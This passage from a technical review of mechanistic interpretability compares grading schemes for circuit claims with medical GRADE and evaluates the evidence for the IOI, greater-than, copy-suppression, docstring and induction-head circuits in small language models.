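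A paper could follow all five and still have weak evidence, because openly assuming that no parallel pathway exists doesn't make it true. But the protocol would let a critic find and test that assumption without first reconstructing it from the methods.

### Letter grades and continuous review

Lan and colleagues focus more on the review process than on a scale in their June 2026 paper, published in the proceedings of the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how a network performs the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented direct comparison.

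One proposal is an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms after a paper is published. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and auditors would apply them. The initial guidelines include testing on new and altered inputs, reporting cases where the explanation fails, running the same method on random models, and checking whether the result depends on the choice of corrupted prompts.

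The platform would also record what each claim depends on. For instance, the sufficiency claim for the IOI circuit depends on the 87% figure, which depends on averages over roughly seven sentences per template. If a replication with more sentences changed that figure, the platform could alert everyone following a claim that relies on it. Ordinary citations can't do this because they point to a whole paper instead of a particular result.

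The appendices to Lan and colleagues' paper illustrate automated auditing with a simple system in which a language model works through a checklist and gives letter grades from A to E. The main text offers no evidence that these grades match those of experts. Lan and colleagues want people to verify automated auditors' output, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They also state that the paper does not aim to settle on specific guidelines.

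Guidelines like these need testing. One of their examples defines a minimal circuit as one in which removing any single part makes performance worse. An auditor who applied this rule could mark the IOI circuit down for its backup name movers, even though Wang and colleagues' minimality test allows for them.

### What each scale puts in order

A high grade means something different in each scheme:

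| Scheme | What a higher grade reflects | Who assigned the grades | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | Breadth of evidence | Unnamed assessors | None |
| Joshi and colleagues | Strength of the causal question that the method can answer | Language models, with some human checks | Alpha of 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording |
| Lin and Liu | Disclosure and testing of assumptions | One coder for full texts, two people for abstracts | Kappa of 0.26 to 0.56 for abstracts |
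| Lan and colleagues | Adherence to research guidelines | A language model, in an illustration | None in the main text |

The IOI study can therefore get quite different results from the three schemes without contradiction. Mechanistic Validity places it at the second of five levels. On the ladder, its ablations count as interventions, and calling the result "the circuit" could create a one-rung gap between claim and evidence. In Lin and Liu's audit, the study partly discusses its assumptions and substitutes validation scores for the rest of that discussion. Averaging these results would make no sense, because a clearer abstract could improve the ladder result without adding any evidence about GPT-2 small.

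The schemes also set different standards for calling a component "necessary". In Mechanistic Validity, showing that ablating the component harms the task more than random ablation does is enough to establish necessity, but this takes a claim only to level 2. Joshi and colleagues place "necessary" on the highest rung, because it implies that a particular output would have been different without the component. The same ablation experiment can therefore establish necessity under the first scheme but not under the second.

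None of the scales directly measures how well the evidence distinguishes a circuit from the alternatives. Mechanistic Validity comes closest, with its Underdetermined verdict and a criterion for excluding alternatives. The IOI case study rates that criterion "Weak" and lists it among the reasons the claim falls short of level 3. Yet it rates interpretive validity as a whole "Strong", and *Verdicts* doesn't list excluding alternatives as a requirement for level 3.

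### Comparison with GRADE

Mechanistic Validity cites GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) as a precedent, as do Lan and colleagues. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In a typical review of a treatment, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Assessors then lower or raise the rating for stated reasons.

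Several of the reasons for lowering it have counterparts in circuit research:

| Problem in GRADE | Possible counterpart for a circuit |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Different ablations or prompt sets give conflicting scores |
| Indirectness | The tests use template sentences, but the claim is about ordinary text |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval is too wide to support the claim |
| Publication bias | Researchers publish the circuits that worked and leave out the failures |

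GRADE rates the whole body of evidence about one outcome, which may include many trials by separate groups. Most circuits have one original study and a few reanalyses, often of the same model and templates. Testing the model on another 100,000 Mary and John sentences makes an estimate more precise, but it provides little of the independent replication that repeating a trial in another hospital would.

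GRADE also reports the size of an effect separately from the certainty about it, so doctors can be highly certain that a drug helps only a little. A very large effect can raise the certainty rating, because bias alone is less likely to explain it. Mechanistic Validity requires a large effect for level 2, so a head that reliably contributes a small amount to the logit difference might never get beyond Proposed, even if the evidence for that contribution is strong.

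### What would validate a scale for circuits

A useful scale would first have to give similar results when different people apply it. To test this, assessors could independently grade the same circuits from the same papers and report their agreement on each criterion. The alpha and kappa figures from Joshi and colleagues and from Lin and Liu suggest that vague criteria would be the main obstacle, because coders disagreed most about how to interpret wording.

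Assessors can agree and still be wrong, so the scale would also need testing on claims with known answers. Shi and colleagues did something similar with their statistical tests, which the hard-coded circuits passed. For a grading scale, researchers could take models built around a known circuit, write true and false claims about them, and give assessors the claims and experimental results without revealing which claims are true. The false claims would have to be hard to spot, such as a claim for a circuit that scores well but works differently from the model.

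Testing the scheme on built models would also give its levels a common meaning. Suppose 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones reached "Mechanistically supported". Reaching that level would have a likelihood ratio of 6, and researchers could check whether the ratio was similar for different tasks. They could also test whether capping the grade at the weakest dimension identifies true claims better than averaging the dimensions does. As with other tests on built models, the results might not carry over to GPT-2 small.

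A third test of a grading scale is whether other groups later overturn its highly graded claims less often than its low-graded ones. Joshi and colleagues recorded whether each finding in their sample had replicated, which would have allowed a similar test of the gap, but they did not publish the comparison. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* makes prediction part of the evidence. Researchers register a prediction and test it blind on models they have not studied, then intervene on the mechanism, then check whether the claim generalises.

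Testing whether a circuit claim's level predicts whether it will hold up would require many more graded circuits than exist now. Mechanistic Validity's index has 13 case studies, not all of them about circuits, and seven are at the same level. IOI, greater-than and docstring are all Causally suggestive, so the level can't predict which of the three is most likely to hold up.

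## Five well-studied circuits side by side

Mechanistic Validity gives the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits the same grade, although researchers tested them in quite different ways. The claims about copy suppression and induction heads are of two other kinds, the first about a single head and the second about a mechanism that recurs in many models.

### Greater-than

Any two-digit number above 32 correctly completes the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 such sentences. On average, the model gave the correct endings 81.7 percentage points more total probability than the incorrect ones. In their account, seven attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years.

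The main test gave the circuit the real sentence and the rest of the model the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. The probability difference between correct and wrong endings fell to 72.7 points, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%). The reverse test gave the altered year to the circuit and the real one to the rest of the model. The difference was then −36.6 points, so the model favoured wrong endings. The floor for this measure is probably below zero too. If it were −36.6, the score corrected for that floor would be 92%.

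*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* also examines the weights of MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. No single neuron can make the comparison, because each one always favours the same years and only the strength of its effect varies. The ten most important neurons together roughly favour the right years, and the top 100 or 200 do so more sharply.

It is less clear what the MLPs compute. The signals they receive are ordered by start year, which would suit comparing numbers. But deleting the dimensions that carry this order changed little, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output still left a difference of 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the MLPs instead look up memorised lists of later years. Mechanistic Validity nonetheless counts the ordering evidence as the circuit's main strength.

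The tests on other prompts are more convincing. The circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about events that started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, though adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also uses the same circuit when it wrongly favours years after 32 to complete "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17".

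### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* claims to explain what this head does in all kinds of text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this, *Copy Suppression* strips the head of everything except the claimed function. For each earlier token, the experimenters kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest of the output with averages. They then compared the stripped head with one whose whole direct effect they had mean-ablated:

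effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with the stripped head ÷ KL divergence with the head ablated)

On a large sample of web text, the result was 76.9%, but this figure depends a good deal on the measure. The average change in the model's prediction error gives 82%, though gains and losses can cancel in that average. The size of the change at each token gives only 45%.

Head 10.7 had the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but the filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. Head 10.7's score of 76.9% is therefore weaker evidence for copy suppression than it would be if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

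The evidence is good on what the head does to a token it attends to, and weaker on how it chooses one. The weights show that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The weights also suggest that a strong prediction of a token draws the head's attention to earlier copies of it, which held for 95.7% of the vocabulary. This rule fits the weights better than the simpler one that the head matches identical tokens. But these tests used idealised inputs. When the experimenters computed the head's attention in real text from the predictions alone, they recovered 25% of its effect, or 61% after adding related words and fitting two adjustments for every token.

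### The docstring circuit

*Docstring official*, a documentation page for circuit-testing software, credits this circuit to a 2023 blog post by Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak. They studied a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Suppose a Python function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and its documentation has described load and size so far. The model should name files next. It names the correct argument on about 75% of such prompts.

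In the proposed circuit, two heads carry the word "size" forward to "files" in the function's definition. A second pair, which shares head 1.4 with the first, finds "size" as the most recent name in the documentation. Two heads in the last layer then match these two records of "size" and copy "files". A follow-up analysis of 5,000 training prompts found that head 1.4 has many other attention patterns, so no single label describes it.

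Heimersheim and Janiak traced these steps by patching in activations from prompts with different argument names. They kept eight heads and resample-ablated the others. On a harder version of the task, the circuit chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing, so it recovered 64% of the model's improvement over guessing. They appear to have used 50 prompts, so the 42% could be off by about 14 points in either direction. Adding three more heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58%.

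The test kept or replaced whole heads. *Docstring official* notes that the test did not patch the specific edges Heimersheim and Janiak described, and that they left some token positions unspecified. The score is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections between them.

### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a repeated sequence, such as "Durs" followed by "leys". In the simplest version, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed "Durs" earlier in the text, and copies it.

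Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, make the much broader claim that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning. They measure in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across 34 models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

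Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models. The evidence there is mostly that induction heads form in the same short period of training in which in-context learning improves. Another change, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could cause both. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they had lacked. They grade their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models.

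A newer experiment partly fills this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zero-ablated all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while the largest did much worse than before ablation but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

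Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, but this behaviour alone doesn't establish the mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that more complicated combinations of heads could produce the same behaviour, for example by matching several preceding tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings, and the latter heads are important for translation.

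The evidence from weights has a mixed history. A co-author of the 2021 paper that first described induction heads later wrote in a forum comment that a software bug had led the team to misunderstand the ones in its two-layer models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) provides a firmer result for a simplified model and task. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and finds in experiments that three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head.

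### The comparison

Of the five circuits, only IOI and greater-than have an entry in every column below. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained tiny models on IOI alone. A two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well as one with more heads. The task itself therefore doesn't require 26 heads, and a model's success on it is weak evidence about which mechanism the model uses.

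Shi and colleagues supplied the p-values and the comparisons with random circuits of a given size. Their completeness result shows whether the rest of the model still carries information related to task performance. "Rivals" covers both other circuits and other explanations of the same circuit. "Not found" means there is no known published result.

| Circuit | Behaviour preserved | Second ablation tried | Random baseline | Completeness | Stability | Rivals sought | Algorithm tested | Scope tested |
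|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 87% of logit difference | 95.6% with means, 64.4% with resampling | Beats random circuits with 90% of the edges | Fails (p = 0.01) | 67% overlap between resampled datasets | Two working circuits share 4.1% of their edges | Position signal confirmed; 15.2% of errors matched | Scores 129% and 259% when "Mary" is repeated |
| Greater-than | 89.5% of probability difference | Zeros change the necessity result | Beats random circuits with 90% of the edges | Fails (p < 0.001) | 1% of edges in a circuit certified against prompt edits | Memorised lists not ruled out | Ten neurons roughly favour later years | 98.8%, 88.9% and 67.8% on three other prompts |
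| Copy suppression | 76.9% of one head's effect | Not found | Highest of the late heads, but many exceed 50% | Head 11.10 often compensates for ablation | Not found | Matching identical tokens fits the weights less well | 84.7% of vocabulary suppressed; attention rule recovers 25% to 61% | General web text; similar heads in GPT-2 Medium |
| Docstring | 42% accuracy (model 56%, chance 17%) | Not found | Beats random circuits with 30% of the edges | Fails (p = 0.01) | Not found | Copying by position, tested with extra arguments | Patching traces the names; weights not found | 34% agreement with the model on new prompts |
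| Induction heads | Not found as a share | Not found | Removing random heads does little harm | Passes (p = 0.67) | Not found | Matching longer sequences fits better | 35% for the simple account, 86% for an extended one | 34 models, with causal tests mainly in small ones |

The stability results for IOI and greater-than concern circuits that algorithms found, not the original ones.

### Which circuits can be ordered

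The percentages in the first column measure different things, so they don't rank the circuits. The figure for copy suppression is a share of one head's influence on the output, so even a perfect score would leave nearly all of GPT-2 small unexplained. The IOI and greater-than figures come from more similar experiments, but IOI uses logits and greater-than uses probabilities, and their floors differ.

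Shi and colleagues applied one test of preserved behaviour, the equivalence test, to four of the circuits. All four failed, with IOI the closest to passing and induction the furthest. But only induction passed on completeness, possibly because there was too little data.

The circuits can be only partially ranked by their results against random baselines. The IOI and greater-than circuits got the same result in the same model. The docstring and induction circuits both outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges, but in much smaller models, where a random circuit of that size is a different kind of baseline. The experiments on copy suppression and on induction heads in larger models used other heads as the comparison, so their results can't be ranked with the rest.

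The five circuits differ in scope. Researchers have studied induction heads in the most models, while the claim about head 10.7 covers the widest range of text. Greater-than has a better record on related prompts than IOI. Its circuit stays close to the model's performance on two of the three related prompts and explains a systematic mistake the model makes, whereas the IOI circuit becomes more confident than the model when "Mary" is repeated. Docstring has the least support of these three circuits, since it agrees with the model on only 34% of new prompts for the same task.

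Head 10.7 allows one direct comparison between studies. Wang and colleagues tested it as a negative name mover and found that, in about 98% of samples, the names it attended to were among the five tokens it lowered most. In the other study, which tested the whole vocabulary, the figure was 84.7%, even though the limit was loosened to the ten tokens lowered most. The weights therefore support the narrower claim about names more strongly, although the broader claim explains more of what the head does.

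### Missing tests and failed tests

Copy suppression, docstring and induction heads have no results for a second type of ablation or for overlap between repeated analyses. These gaps are not evidence against the circuits, and a researcher could fill several quickly, for example by repeating the docstring test with mean ablation and a few thousand prompts. Mechanistic Validity also notes the lack of a systematic comparison of methods for induction heads, but still gives them the highest grade of the five.

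Researchers did test the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits for completeness, and all three failed. More prompts would probably make those failures clearer. The docstring circuit's low agreement with its model is also a failure, at least for the version that Geng and colleagues tested.

IOI has some of the worst results in the table partly because researchers have tested it the most. Counting failures would rank it below copy suppression, which nobody seems to have tested in the same ways. Counting passes would favour IOI, again because it has been tested more. Mechanistic Validity lists the use of a single ablation method as a gap in the evidence for greater-than, but Shi and colleagues have since tried zero ablation, and the necessity result changed. Filling a gap can therefore make a claim look weaker even though more is now known about it.

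### Variable binding or positional copying

Mechanistic Validity describes the docstring claim as "variable binding", meaning that the model tracks which name belongs to which argument. It rates the exclusion of alternatives as weak because a simpler rule, positional copying, would give the same answers. Under that rule, the model fills in the third argument to be documented by copying the third name in the definition.

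Heimersheim and Janiak had already considered this rule. They added extra names to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer. Suppose the documentation has described load and size, and the definition gains two arguments called mode and path:

| Rule | load, size, files, last | mode, path, load, size, files, last |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the third name | files | load |
| Copy the first name not yet documented | files | mode |
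| Find the last documented name and copy the next one | files | files |

The three rules give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so no number of those prompts could distinguish them. On prompts with extra names, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time. If it had only been counting, it should have done no better than guessing, which would be right 17% of the time, and the chance of a result this good on 50 prompts would be less than one in a hundred million. The eight heads alone also did better than guessing, with 42% right.

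The case study doesn't mention this experiment, and it places the circuit in GPT-2 small instead of the four-layer model. The experiment could change a grade, because the site calls the docstring circuit Underdetermined on one page and Causally suggestive on another. The result is far more likely under matching than under pure counting, so Causally suggestive fits better. The next level would still require other evidence, such as a test of whether the heads affect docstrings more than other tasks.

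The result gives much less support to the claim of variable binding. Finding "size" and copying the next name requires no record of which name belongs to which argument. The model may also use counting on ordinary prompts, as Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure it did. Its accuracy fell from about 75% on those prompts to 56%, as expected if counting had been helping, although the longer definitions could also have made the task harder. According to the case study, variable binding predicts that the circuit tracks positions and not names, but positional copying predicts this too, so the prediction doesn't distinguish them.

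Changing the order of the documentation would test the matching rule. Suppose the definition lists load, size, files and last, but the documentation describes size first and then load. Under the matching rule, the model should name size again. A model that keeps track of which arguments it has already documented should name files or last instead. If the eight heads produced size, the evidence would favour matching over binding. If they did not, the matching account would need revision, even though the heads would still score 42% on the earlier test.
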